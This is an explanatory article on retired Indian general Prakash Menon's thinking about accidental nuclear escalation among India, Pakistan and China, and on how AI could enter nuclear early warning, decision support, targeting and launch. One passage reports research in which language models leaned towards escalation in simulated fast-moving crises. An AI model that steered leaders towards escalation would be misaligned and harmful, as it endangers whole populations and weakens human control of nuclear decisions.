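# Prakash Menon on AI in nuclear command and control and deterrence between India, Pakistan and China

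## Who Prakash Menon is, and how three nuclear powers face one another

Prakash Menon is a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army who writes on nuclear strategy, especially how a small war between nuclear-armed neighbours could turn nuclear without any leader choosing it. In a May 2023 column, he called on India to declare that artificial intelligence (AI) will never launch its nuclear weapons without a human decision. India has territorial disputes with both Pakistan and China, and all three states have nuclear weapons. Indian officials hardly ever discuss AI in connection with nuclear weapons. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that most of the Indian discussion comes from academics and retired officers, and cited Menon's column as part of it.

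### Career

Menon joined the army in 1972. He commanded counter-insurgency operations in Kashmir, held a senior staff post in the army's Northern Command, responsible for operations in Jammu and Kashmir, and headed the National Defence College in New Delhi, according to *Lt General (Dr) Prakash Menon*, his profile at the Takshashila Institution, the Bangalore policy centre where he now works.

He retired from the army in 2011 and stayed in government as Military Adviser in the National Security Council Secretariat. ISB, an Indian business school, lists him in that post from May 2011 to 2017, but it has probably combined two jobs. The Takshashila profile and Asia Centre Bangalore's *Lt General (Dr) Prakash Menon, AVSM, PVSM, VSM* (2024) both list him as Officer on Special Duty in the same secretariat from 2015, and the Asia Centre gives 2017 as the end of that job. He then became the first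 director of Takshashila's Strategic Studies Programme, as the institution announced in *Gen Prakash Menon is Takshashila's first Director of Strategic Studies*, and he still holds the post.

Menon's doctorate, from Madras University, was on limited war and nuclear deterrence between India and Pakistan. Limited war here means conventional war that a government keeps small in aims, area and force so that it does not turn nuclear. His book *The Strategy Trap* (2018) is also about India and Pakistan.

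Menon has written little directly about AI in nuclear forces. Of the roughly 150 articles that the Asia Centre lists, one has AI in its title. His writing on escalation includes the thesis, the book and a long 2022 journal paper, so the AI column has to be read in light of that work.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and communications a state uses to decide on nuclear use and pass the order to its forces. In a state with early warning, the chain starts with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars that pick up the missile as it climbs. Analysts at a command post compare the reports, discard apparent errors, and tell the leadership what seems to be coming and how long they have to respond. Advisers lay out the options, and whoever holds the authority decides. The order goes out in code to missile units, air bases and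 submarines, whose crews check that it is genuine before they fire.

The time available can be very short. In *World nuclear forces*, the SIPRI Yearbook chapter that estimates the world's arsenals, Kristensen and Korda (2026) cite a US Defense Department assessment of China's new early-warning system. The system's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars can then probably confirm the track. Russia and the United States also require two independent kinds of sensor to agree, so that one faulty sensor cannot start a war.

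A government with such a system can adopt launch on warning, firing when its sensors indicate an attack and before any warhead has landed. It can instead absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards. This leaves more time to think, but it works only if enough weapons, leaders and communications survive the first strike, a property strategists call survivability.

AI could enter this chain at four places, and people who argue about "AI in nuclear weapons" often have different ones in mind.

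In early warning, software would sort sensor data and judge whether a signal is a missile. Saalman cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make detection more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. But software trained to trust a satellite might pass on a false alarm that a person might catch. Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t* recounts how, in 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm and did not report it to the people who could order a counter-attack.

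Decision support comes a step later, when a program summarises the situation, estimates what the other side will do, or ranks possible responses. A human still decides, but how much they add depends on whether they have time to question the summary.

Targeting means finding the other side's forces and matching weapons to them, and AI can matter in targeting even if a state keeps it out of its own launch procedure. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing whose authors worried that AI-assisted American reconnaissance could track mobile missile launchers. A country that relies on hiding its launchers would then doubt whether it could retaliate, and the authors expected that doubt to push leaders towards striking first.

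Launch comes last. In an autonomous launch, a machine releases a nuclear weapon without a human decision. The title of Menon's 2023 column refers to this case.

It is hard to establish how much of this exists, because every nuclear-armed state keeps its command systems secret. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to many of these systems. Their working assumption is that it is used mainly for maintenance forecasts, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. Governments broadly agree that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* points out that they have not agreed on what control consists of. This lack of agreement matters most for decision support, where a person can approve an order that software has almost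 entirely written.

### Three postures

India set out its nuclear doctrine in a one-page statement from the Prime Minister's Office (2003), issued on 4 January. Under its central pledge of no first use, India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on Indian forces anywhere. Retaliation will be "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage". The one exception to the pledge is that India keeps the option of a nuclear reply to a major biological or chemical attack.

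The same statement puts civilians in charge through a Nuclear Command Authority with two councils. Only the Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, can authorise nuclear use. The Executive Council, under the National Security Adviser, gives advice and carries out the Political Council's directives. A military commander-in-chief manages the forces. The cabinet's security committee also approved alternate chains of command for retaliation "in all eventualities", which presumably covers a first strike that kills the leadership. The published text does not specify who would then decide. An earlier draft, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, gave the authority to the prime minister "or the designated successor(s)".

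India describes its arsenal as a credible minimum deterrent, meaning only as many weapons as it needs for assured retaliation. The limit is looser than it sounds. In *India's Nuclear Doctrine Debate*, Rajagopalan (2016) quotes B. S. Nagal, a former commander of India's nuclear forces, as saying that the number "has to be dynamic" because the adversaries' arsenals grow every year. The strategist K. Subrahmanyam argued instead that leaders are deterred by the punishment their own country would suffer, so a modest force is enough if it survives.

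Rajagopalan also found that Indian strategists almost unanimously reject the word "massive". The reason is that Pakistan has rejected no first use and has developed short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons for the battlefield. Pakistan might fire one at an Indian armoured column that had crossed the border. Because the 2003 text covers Indian forces anywhere, India would then be committed to devastating Pakistan over a strike on some tanks, and to accepting whatever Pakistan did to Indian cities in return. Pakistani planners may doubt that any Indian prime minister would do this. Rajagopalan suggests that India may need some form of graduated retaliation instead.

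Pakistan has not pledged no first use, partly because it is the smaller power. It lost the war of 1971 badly, and Zulfikar Ali Bhutto took the political decision to build a bomb soon afterwards. Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first is meant to deter an Indian conventional attack, and a no-first-use pledge would remove that threat. In a parliamentary question recorded in Rajya Sabha's *Review of nuclear defence policy* (2003), an Indian member said Pakistan's president had threatened to use nuclear weapons if India waged a conventional war, including any violation of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir.

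Menon (2022) describes the history of the short-range weapons in *The China–India–Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma and Accidental War*. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India mobilised its army against Pakistan. The crisis led Indian planners to the idea, which became known as Cold Start, of stationing attacking forces close to the border so that they could move before Pakistan was ready. Pakistan moved its own formations forward and adopted tactical nuclear weapons.

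Menon calls Pakistan's argument from India's conventional strength overblown, since China has helped to build up Pakistan's conventional forces and India must also guard its northern border and the Indian Ocean. He adds that Pakistan's army exaggerates the threat to protect its influence at home. His point about divided Indian forces is fair. His claim about the army's motives is harder to test, and he spent much of his career on the Indian side of the border with Pakistan.

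The two doctrines are opposites on paper, but for a long time they were hard to tell apart in peacetime practice. Rajagopalan cites the political scientist Rajesh Basrur, who observed that Pakistan did not keep weapons deployed on high alert, even though it refused to make a no-first-use pledge, and that India and Pakistan deployed their forces in much the same way. Alert level, meaning how close weapons are to being ready to fire, is separate from declared policy.

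China announced a no-first-use policy soon after its first nuclear test in 1964 and reaffirmed it in a white paper in November 2025. Command rests with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body. Saalman cites an American study in which nuclear orders are expected to go directly from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. China's nuclear force is changing fast. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The US Defense Department counts more than 100 missiles loaded into three new silo fields, though SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for the same yearbook, gives the number as "hundreds". No public evidence shows that these missiles carry nuclear warheads.

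The Defense Department also believes China is moving towards launch on warning. Such a launch would be compatible with the pledge only if the warning was correct, because only then would the other side have fired first.

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for the three arsenals are these:

| State | Warheads, January 2025 | Warheads, January 2026 | Possibly deployed, January 2026 | No-first-use pledge |
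|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 | Yes |
| India | 180 | 190 | 12 | Yes, with an exception for chemical and biological attack |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 | No |

The figures for deployed warheads are the least certain. For decades China and India were believed to store warheads apart from missiles, which makes an accidental or hasty launch very difficult. Kristensen and Korda think the 12 Indian warheads may occasionally go to sea on a single submarine, but they consider the number quite uncertain. India's government has not acknowledged it, according to *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, from the Indian policy institute IMPRI.

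### Why Menon calls it a trilemma

Menon uses the word "trilemma" for a three-sided rivalry in which no two states can settle their nuclear affairs without the third, rather than in its usual sense of a choice among three bad options. He wrote the 2022 paper for a project run by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and the Toda Peace Institute, and the project's title also included the word.

In Menon's account, China arms itself against the United States. It built the bomb because Washington had threatened it with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and the Taiwan crisis, and it is now expanding its force so that enough of it would survive an American attack. India, which lost a border war to China in 1962 and watched it test a bomb two years later, has to plan for China, for Pakistan, and for the two acting together, while Pakistan plans only for India. An American decision can therefore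 affect Pakistan through China and India, even if nobody in Washington had Pakistan in mind. South Asian Voices (2026), an online journal on the region's security, uses the term "strategic chain" for the part of this sequence in which Indian moves against China inevitably alarm Pakistan. For example, Kristensen and Korda see India's recent investment in longer-range missiles as aimed mostly at China, but Pakistan has to reckon with the same growing arsenal.

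Menon traces China's help to Pakistan to the early 1970s, when Pakistan helped arrange the opening between Beijing and Washington. He sees Chinese cooperation on Pakistan's bomb as growing out of that, and reports of this cooperation became one of India's reasons for building its own bomb. He writes that China still gives Pakistan political support and technology, which worries him more than anything China and India might do to each other directly. He thinks a nuclear crisis between China and India would need a major Chinese offensive across the Himalayas, a possibility he places "mostly in the military imagination". China has done well by taking territory in slices too small to provoke a war, so it has little reason to change its approach.

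Menon judged in 2022 that a Chinese move to higher alert was unlikely to have much effect on India's posture. That judgment looks less secure now that India may have begun sending armed submarines on patrol, three years later. The patrols would not refute him, because India had been working towards a sea-based force for years and a missile submarine without warheads aboard deters nobody. But two of the three states may now have some weapons ready to fire in peacetime, when previously none did.

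The three countries also have no forum in which to discuss it. India and Pakistan have some agreements meant to prevent accidental nuclear war. China does not recognise India as a nuclear-armed power, so Menon expects it to refuse bilateral talks on nuclear confidence-building.

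## Why Menon thinks a small war could become nuclear by accident

Menon doubts that better communication alone would be enough. India already has political, diplomatic and military links with Pakistan and China, and he thinks they could fail once a small clash starts to escalate. He became interested in the problem through a disagreement inside the Indian military.

When India became a declared nuclear power in 1998, Menon was an instructor at the armed forces' staff college. A visiting general told the staff that nothing would change for the services, and Menon argued with him until the commandant told Menon to be quiet. He tells the story in The Seen and the Unseen's *India in the Nuclear Age*, a podcast interview about his book *The Strategy Trap*. A few years later he commanded a brigade in Kashmir during the mobilisation that followed the attack on India's parliament. He drew up plans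 to capture territory while preparing a thesis arguing that a big war with Pakistan was no longer possible. India eventually sent its troops home, and Menon counts that as support for the thesis, though it is weak evidence. The army concluded from the same outcome that its strike formations had taken too long to reach the border.

### The trap

Menon starts from India's aim in a war with Pakistan, which he takes to be ending Pakistan's use of terrorism. He thinks neither a large war nor a small one would achieve this.

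In a large war, India would have to defeat the Pakistani army, which Menon thinks controls the country whether or not it is formally in power. He says in the interview that this defeat would probably lead to civil disorder, perhaps a jihadist takeover, and refugees crossing into India because geography leaves them nowhere else to go. Victory would therefore make India less safe. When the interviewer suggested that the army would use nuclear weapons before it was defeated, Menon agreed and asked why India would want to put it in that position.

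A small war would do too little damage to change Pakistan's policy. It might even help the Pakistani army, whose standing at home depends on the Indian threat. Tanvi Kulkarni, who reviewed *The Strategy Trap* for The Wire, describes the paradox as having to win the conventional war while avoiding the nuclear one. The closer India came to winning, the more reason Pakistan would have to use its nuclear weapons. Chengappa (2018), in another review of the book, traces the difficulty to two coexisting ideas of military preparation: preparing to fight and win a war, and preparing so that war does not happen.

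Reviewers differ on how much fighting Menon considers possible. Subramaniam (2019), in a review of *The Strategy Trap*, writes that Menon is convinced India has adequate room for a limited war below the nuclear threshold. In the interview, Menon agrees with those who think conventional war with Pakistan is no longer practical. Kulkarni reconciles most of this by reading Menon as conceding that India has room to use force but doubting that force would achieve its political aim. Menon is still not fully consistent. In the interview he accepts the Kargil conflict of 1999, when India drove Pakistani troops off heights they had occupied in Kashmir, as a successful limited war, but in 2022 he wrote that limited war "remains untested in practice".

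Menon is harsher about Cold Start, India's plan for a quick attack from the border, which he calls "military fiction". Pakistan cancelled India's head start by moving its own formations forward, and the Pakistani army gained a new argument for its importance. According to the Stimson Center, the American analysts George Perkovich and Toby Dalton reached a similar judgment. They thought Cold Start could weaken the Pakistani army's hold on politics only through a decisive battlefield victory, which would invite nuclear use.

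Menon wants India to respond to an attack, since he thinks no Indian politician could do otherwise. In *The Strategy Trap*, he recommends destroying targets from a distance instead of capturing territory. In the interview, he says this would be retribution, with a brief effect on Pakistan and a larger one on an angry Indian public. He also saw that a government that wins votes with a strike will want to publicise it, which makes it harder for Pakistan not to retaliate.

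### How nobody's choice becomes a nuclear war

In his 2022 paper, Menon explains how a small war could turn nuclear even if both governments wanted to avoid it. He assumes that leaders will almost certainly not choose nuclear war. American and Soviet leaders agreed in the 1980s that such a war cannot be won and must never be fought, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin repeated this in 2021. Menon compares deliberate first use against another nuclear power to "committing suicide due to the fear of death". He also notes that Indian and Pakistani leaders stopped short of deliberate escalation in 1999, 2001 and 2008.

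This assumption is less secure for Pakistan than for India. Pakistan's doctrine rests on the threat to use nuclear weapons first, and Menon implies in the interview that an army facing destruction might carry out that threat. His claim therefore holds only if governments can keep the fighting well short of that point.

Menon thinks a small war could become nuclear by accident because of friction, the term the nineteenth-century Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used for the errors, delays and accidents that make war depart from plan. Most writing on accidental nuclear war is about misjudgement and misperception, which Menon notes still require someone to make a decision. He wants more attention paid to what happens when two military systems engage each other and events move faster than anyone's decisions. The one technical failure he describes is a malfunctioning early-warning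 system in a state that launches on warning. The United States and Russia fit that description, and China may soon, but India and Pakistan do not, and he never says exactly how friction would set off a weapon in their case.

Menon also considers anger, drawing on Clausewitz's description of war as a trinity of hatred and enmity, chance, and political reason. Clausewitz compared war to an object suspended between three magnets. In Menon's version, each country has its own trinity, whose forces pull against one another and against those of the other country. He expects hatred to pull hardest after a terrorist attack. Political reason has won every time so far, but he sees no guarantee that it will continue to. His remarks on elections suggest a worse problem than the magnet image does, because if a leader can gain votes by hitting Pakistan hard, political calculation and public anger pull in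 the same direction.

If anger and friction escalate a conflict far enough, one side puts its nuclear weapons on alert. Menon writes that accidental or inadvertent use then becomes more probable, and in *The Strategy Trap* he treats alerting as a red line. He does not explain why, but an alert removes the safeguard of storing warheads and missiles separately. Once crews have joined warhead and missile and driven the launcher out of its base, a mistaken or unauthorised launch becomes possible, and the other side may think they are preparing to fire.

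The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much risk alerts add. Menon observes that past confrontations have quite often put nuclear weapons on higher alert, and none of those ended in nuclear war. He credits caution and perhaps "providence", which he does not want to rely on. Kulkarni raises a more practical problem. Alert levels work as red lines only if each side can see them change, and new weapons will make these traditional markers redundant. An obvious example is a submarine that already carries warheads on a peacetime patrol.

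### Surprise attacks and small bombs

Two common ideas in nuclear strategy would undercut Menon's case for low alert, and he rejects both.

A state that fears a "bolt from the blue", a surprise strike that destroys its nuclear forces before it can use them, has good reason to keep its weapons ready. Menon argues that a successful strike would take so many nuclear explosions that the effects on the climate would endanger the attacker too. He puts the dangerous number as low as "the low hundreds" and cites research on worldwide disruption from even a limited India–Pakistan exchange. However, he notes in the interview that the smoke in such a war would come from South Asia's dense and combustible cities. A strike confined to remote bases would presumably do less to the climate. Some planners will also go on fearing a surprise attack until they accept the science, which he concedes they will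 do only under public pressure.

The other idea is that a small nuclear strike on a battlefield could shock the enemy into stopping. Menon argues that a weapon's effect determines whether it is tactical or strategic. Shooting the American president with a pistol would have a strategic effect, though nobody would call the pistol a strategic weapon. The first nuclear weapon used in war since 1945 would likewise have consequences far beyond the tanks it destroyed.

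He then considers the Indian prime minister's position after such a strike, in which Pakistan would have used one small weapon and left India's arsenal intact. A proportionate reply would be safe only if Pakistan answered it proportionately, and the prime minister would have to trust Pakistan to do so in the middle of a nuclear war. Hitting as hard as possible to try to limit the damage to India might look safer.

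Menon is persuasive about the pressure to hit hard, but he does not show that it would prevail. According to Kulkarni, the book describes Pakistan's threat of early battlefield use and India's threat of massive retaliation as "competing bluffs", and points to some flexibility in India's wording. If India might respond with less than massive retaliation, Pakistan could still hope that a small strike would end in a bargain. Menon replies that nobody knows what would happen after the first nuclear weapon was used, and that no political stake justifies the risk.

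### A crisis on two fronts

The 2022 paper combines all this in one scenario. Menon imagines China deliberately raising tension on its border with India. At the same time, there is a terrorist attack from Pakistan. The Indian public demands revenge, and the government retaliates against Pakistan. Hatred on both sides and the accidents of combat then push the fighting past what either government planned. In the extreme case, one of them puts its nuclear weapons on alert.

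In the scenario, China ties down Indian troops and money in the north. It need not attack to do this, which is consistent with Menon's view that a major Himalayan offensive is unlikely. He does not explain how pressure in the north adds to the danger in the west. An army already stretched might have fewer ways to respond to Pakistan and less time to choose among them. He also does not describe how an alert would lead to a nuclear explosion.

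### May 2025

The book and the paper predate the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025, so applying them to it is an inference from Menon's premises, not his own verdict. Like his scenario, the conflict began with a terrorist attack, when gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Kashmir on 22 April. At 1.05 am on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups, in Operation Sindoor. Open's *Gen Chauhan established the credibility of Operation Sindoor* says the strikes went far beyond India's retaliation in 2016 and 2019.

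General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, described the planning in a lecture in August 2026. Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted something big, and the defence minister insisted on adding a militant headquarters at Bahawalpur. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Op Sindoor Drone Hit Pak's Kirana Hills by Accident*, Chauhan said that drones could not reach Bahawalpur, so the change committed India to using aircraft. The politicians had enlarged the operation before it began, much as Menon feared. But Chauhan also said that Modi felt no political pressure to act immediately and told the forces to take their time. India waited 15 days, so public anger does not seem to have rushed the government into acting.

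The fighting grew over the next three days, and India began striking Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, is next to the Strategic Plans Division, which controls Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The Tribune's *Op Sindoor negates Pak's nuclear blackmail* cites a New York Times report that the strike inflamed Pakistani fears of an attack on nuclear command. A government with that fear might use its nuclear weapons before it loses the ability to give the order. The Wire's *General Sundarji's ideas on nuclear conflagration remain relevant* makes the same point about the risk of misperception.

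The other site was Kirana Hills, about 10 kilometres north of the Sargodha air base and long linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. India had sent loitering munitions to look for radars around Sargodha. These drones circle in search of a target and then dive onto it. The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) identifies the weapon as the Israeli-designed Harop. Chauhan suggested that one found no radar, used up its two hours of flight time, and came down on a hill.

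Some headlines reported this as fact, but Chauhan offered it only as a possible explanation for images of smoke. Pakistan rejects it. Its foreign ministry spokesperson said that the conflict compromised "no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure", as The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills* (2026) reports. If Chauhan is right, a weapon hit a nuclear-linked site during a war without anyone having decided that it should, which is the clearest example of Menon's friction that South Asia has produced.

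Accounts of how the fighting stopped also conflict. In the Indian version, strikes on Pakistan's airfields led it to phone and ask for talks at about 10 am on 10 May. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, notes that the American vice president and secretary of state were intensely involved in negotiating the ceasefire. Chauhan said India kept striking after the call. The air chief asked whether to strike Sargodha, and Chauhan told him to go ahead, then asked for two more targets. Because of bad weather over one of them, Skardu, the aircraft went to Bholari instead. Chauhan explained that India had resolved to deliver the last strike, a rule that can end a war only if the other side has not adopted it.

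Sood's view is more reassuring. He concludes from the crises since 1999 that Indian and Pakistani leaders have "rather adeptly managed and contained escalation", with more restraint in nuclear rhetoric and action than outsiders assume. The Tribune's *Indo-Pak conflict* also judges that the risk of nuclear use in 2025 was low. The two armies' operations chiefs had a working telephone line, and The Caravan's *Vermillion Lines* (2025) records that the Indian chief called his counterpart on the first day. Sood still sees a risk from mistaken judgment, unchecked passion and misused technology, which is close to Menon's list.

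Sushant Singh, an Indian defence writer, draws the opposite conclusion in The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026), arguing that Chauhan presented missteps as controlled successes and so revealed how easily escalation could happen by accident. Singh cites an Indian naval attaché who said that political leaders had barred the air force from hitting military targets on the first night. Pakistan's air defences therefore stayed intact, which probably contributed to India's loss of fighter jets. The rule was meant to limit the war, but an air force that lost aircraft under it may well ask to destroy the air defences first next time, which would start the war at a higher level of escalation.

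Chauhan said that Pakistan's briefings placed an Indian carrier group 100 to 300 nautical miles from its real position, and that Pakistan was still searching on 12 May for satellite images of its own strikes. He took this as proof of Indian superiority. If it is true, it also means that India was bombing bases near nuclear sites while Pakistan could not see clearly what was happening, which made a misreading more likely.

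Sood is more convincing than Singh about what leaders intended and did, since both governments wanted to stop and did so within four days, but less convincing about how much control they had during the fighting. The conflict supports Menon's points about friction and about politicians enlarging an operation. It does not test his claim that an alert makes an accident more likely, and half of his scenario was missing because the Chinese border stayed quiet. Singh says China contributed by giving Pakistan real-time intelligence.

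Menon's older claim that force cannot settle the dispute has held up better than Chauhan's view of the war. In August 2025 Chauhan said that states could now achieve political objectives through short conflicts, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes as a summary of India's approach. A year later he warned that Pakistan's proxy war remained a major concern (Rana, 2026, *Pak pacts may fuel ‘overconfidence’*). *India needs a new deterrence doctrine* (Hindustan Times, 2026), an opinion article, answers "Apparently, yes" to the question of whether Pakistan would risk another such operation.

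India has meanwhile made it harder for itself to hold back. Modi has promised decisive retaliation for any terrorist attack, according to StratNews Global's *India-Pakistan*. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* adds that India's partners now readily presume Pakistani responsibility, so Indian commentators have come to expect Pakistan to be blamed almost automatically. India struck without publishing evidence of Pakistani state involvement, which a 2026 Small Wars Journal article sympathetic to Pakistan calls a dangerous precedent. In October 2025, India's army chief said the army would not show the same restraint again, ThePrint reported. After the next attack, a prime minister who wanted to wait would have to explain the delay to a public that had heard all this.

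## What Menon says about AI in nuclear forces

Menon wrote his May 2023 column for the twenty-fifth anniversary of India's 1998 nuclear tests, and most of it is about how India's weapons and leaders could survive a nuclear attack. He mentions AI in only three sentences, where he lists it among seven technologies that could affect nuclear forces, says it could play a "major role" in command, and calls for the declaration against autonomous launch.

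He does not appear to have published anything on military AI since then. Raja Menon, who wrote a 2026 column in ThePrint warning that technology may be eroding belief in India's deterrent, is a different person, a retired rear admiral. Adya Madhavan, Prakash Menon's colleague at the Takshashila Institution, discusses autonomous weapons in the institution's *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms* (2025).

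### Command after an attack

Menon wants India to use AI, quantum computing, cyber technology, nanotechnology, robotics, hypersonic missiles and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). He expects these technologies to help both attackers and defenders. India would need money, domestic skills and foreign partners to build them into its arsenal. Menon supports this as long as India keeps its current doctrine, under which nuclear weapons serve a political purpose and never a military one.

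In his 2022 paper, Menon expected less from technology. He wrote that competitors' advantages are "mostly ephemeral" because the other side finds a counter. His example was missile defence, which several countries have pursued for nearly four decades but which could at best protect a couple of cities or sites. Together, the two texts suggest that India has to keep up with its rivals but cannot expect a lasting lead. Menon does not say how much India should spend on keeping up.

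Under India's no-first-use policy, its leaders must be able to order retaliation after a nuclear strike. Menon thinks an adversary might launch a cyber attack before the strike to paralyse communications, and he wants India to keep strengthening its cyber defences. He adds that "Artificial intelligence and quantum computing in particular could also play a major role", but doesn't say which side they would help.

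He probably means that AI would help defenders, because the sentence comes straight after his call for stronger defences. AI can scan a network for signs of intrusion faster than people can. But it can also help attackers. Asia Research Institute describes malware that would adapt to avoid detection and pick its own targets. If Menon does mean that AI would help defenders, he is supporting its use in the network that carries launch orders. Defensive software that wrongly flagged a channel as compromised and shut it down could cut a surviving leader off from the missile crews.

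Menon relies on redundancy to protect against physical attack. Planners normally assume two political leadership groups, so that one can act if the other is killed. He thinks surveillance and weapons have improved enough to justify considering three, ideally two in underground bunkers and one in an aircraft. If India can manage only two, one could be underground and the other airborne. He thinks an airborne command post would add enough to survival and communications that cost should not rule it out.

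Combining bunkers and aircraft makes sense because they are vulnerable in different ways. An enemy may locate a bunker years in advance, while an aircraft is hard to hit in flight but has to land eventually. Because Menon dismisses a "bolt from the blue" attack, the aircraft would not have to fly year-round, which should make the plan cheaper.

However, a third group also adds a third place from which someone could order a nuclear strike. If an attack cut the links between the groups, each would have to work out whether the others were alive and who was in charge. India's published doctrine does not settle who takes over, and Menon does not discuss the question.

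### Early warning and the false alarm

Menon says nothing specific about AI in early warning. The column mentions surveillance only as one of the things new technology could affect. The 2022 paper discusses warning systems without connecting them to AI. Menon calls them natural targets in a conventional war and says they tend to malfunction through "technological failure, human error, or both". He considers launch on warning and similar postures the greatest nuclear risk, in peacetime as well as in war.

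Past false alarms support Menon's point about malfunctions. *Nuclear First Use*, by three other Takshashila researchers (Ramanathan, Mehta and Kini, 2019), lists several. In 1960 an American warning system mistook the moon rising over Norway for a massive Soviet attack. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape by mistake, and the system reported 2,200 Soviet missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip apparently caused more false alarms the next year. The three researchers also connect such malfunctions to AI, which Menon does not. They write that AI could enter every part of nuclear forces, including early warning, and that it is prone to "crippling failures".

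Better software might have caught some of these errors. But real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system will be wrong nearly every time it reports one. Suppose a system examines 10,000 harmless events a year, such as satellite launches and reflections off clouds, and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. It will raise about one false alarm a year. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so every alarm to date would have been false.

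Making the system ten times more accurate would cut the rate to one alarm a decade, and that alarm would still almost certainly be false. After years without an alarm, the officers on duty might be more likely to believe it. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train the software on, so they have to rely on simulations.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on the state's nuclear posture. During a crisis, software might falsely report a salvo of intercontinental missiles to a government that launches on warning. The missiles would take about half an hour to arrive. Detecting and confirming them would take the first few minutes, and the launch order would need several more to reach the crews and get the government's own missiles out of their silos. The leader might have 10 or 15 minutes to decide, and waiting for better evidence could mean losing those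 missiles. A leader who believed the software and ordered a launch would start a nuclear war by mistake.

Boris Yeltsin faced a similar decision in 1995, when a Russian radar station mistook a scientific rocket off Norway for an attack. According to the Asia Research Institute, Russia's strategic forces went on high alert and Yeltsin received the nuclear briefcase, but he suspected a mistake.

In a state that will absorb a strike before it retaliates, the same alarm might send leaders to a bunker or the airborne command post, but they would not yet have a launch order to give. If nothing had exploded half an hour later, they would know the alarm was false. If the alarm had been real, a surviving leadership group could have ordered the retaliation. Menon does not make this argument, but it follows from his premises that his leadership groups would probably do more to protect India from a false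 alarm than a ban on autonomous launch would, because they give a government less reason to hurry.

Waiting does not remove all the danger. Ramanathan and colleagues point out that false alarms can also happen between states that have pledged no first use, although they expect first-use policies to make such alarms more common and more dangerous. An Indian government that believed a false alarm might put its weapons on alert while it waited. Pakistan or China could notice and do the same, and Menon thinks alerts make accidental use more likely. Missiles would also cross the India–Pakistan border in minutes, leaving less time to get leaders to safety.

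A mistaken launch on warning may soon be a practical problem for China. Saalman reports that a state-owned Chinese aerospace company had begun work by 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre in flight. This research could be used to generate warnings for China's leaders, but these reports don't establish that it would be.

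### Advice to leaders

Menon ends the column by warning against "human wisdom being overwhelmed by the promises of machines", without saying which machines he means. This is the closest he comes to discussing decision support. In the 2022 paper, he treats AI as a tool outsiders could use to influence leaders. He describes information campaigns that use machine learning and AI to improve their own performance, and whose targets sometimes do not realise that anyone is manipulating them.

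Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, who is in charge of India's nuclear forces, has a related worry. In NDTV's *AI Already Reshaping India's Wars*, an interview at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he said misinformation was the biggest issue he found in Operation Sindoor. He wants AI to filter it so that commanders are not "unduly loaded", and he favours deploying small AI systems at ground level now. He did not say whether his command uses AI in nuclear warning or planning.

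This kind of filter is decision support even if it never recommends anything, because it affects which reports a commander sees. In May 2025, a false report of an Indian strike on Pakistan's nuclear command could have been dangerous, and so could removing a true report.

According to Saalman, Chinese military researchers connected an experimental military AI system to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. The Chinese military also uses DeepSeek's AI for non-combat support.

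Saalman cites research from outside China in which language models were biased towards escalation in fast, high-pressure crises. One proposed explanation is that their training texts contain more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. The main experiment dates from 2024, and models have changed a great deal since, so it is weak evidence of what current models would advise.

In his other writing, Menon credits political reason with keeping past crises from turning nuclear. If he is right, such software is useful when it gives leaders more time to think and dangerous when it makes them feel they must decide faster. A program that summarises a crisis in seconds could do both, because it saves time but may also lead the generals to expect an answer in minutes. A Chinese expert whom Saalman cites raises the separate concern that leaders may doubt an AI system's conclusion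 in an emergency if they cannot see how the system reached it, which would slow them down.

### Finding missiles and submarines

In the column, Menon would give priority to India's missile submarines, then its land-based missiles, then its aircraft, which depend on fixed bases and are hard to conceal. He expects movement and the size of India's land and seas to help the weapons survive. He worries about cyber attacks on the satellites and ground stations that connect the submarines to their commanders, but does not consider whether AI could help an enemy find the submarines.

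Saalman cites a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. The report warns that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could threaten missile submarines, and suggests adding long-range missiles on mobile land launchers. But researchers at Tsinghua University feared that American AI could track such missiles. If both are right, India's two best ways to hide its nuclear weapons, submarines and mobile launchers, are becoming less safe.

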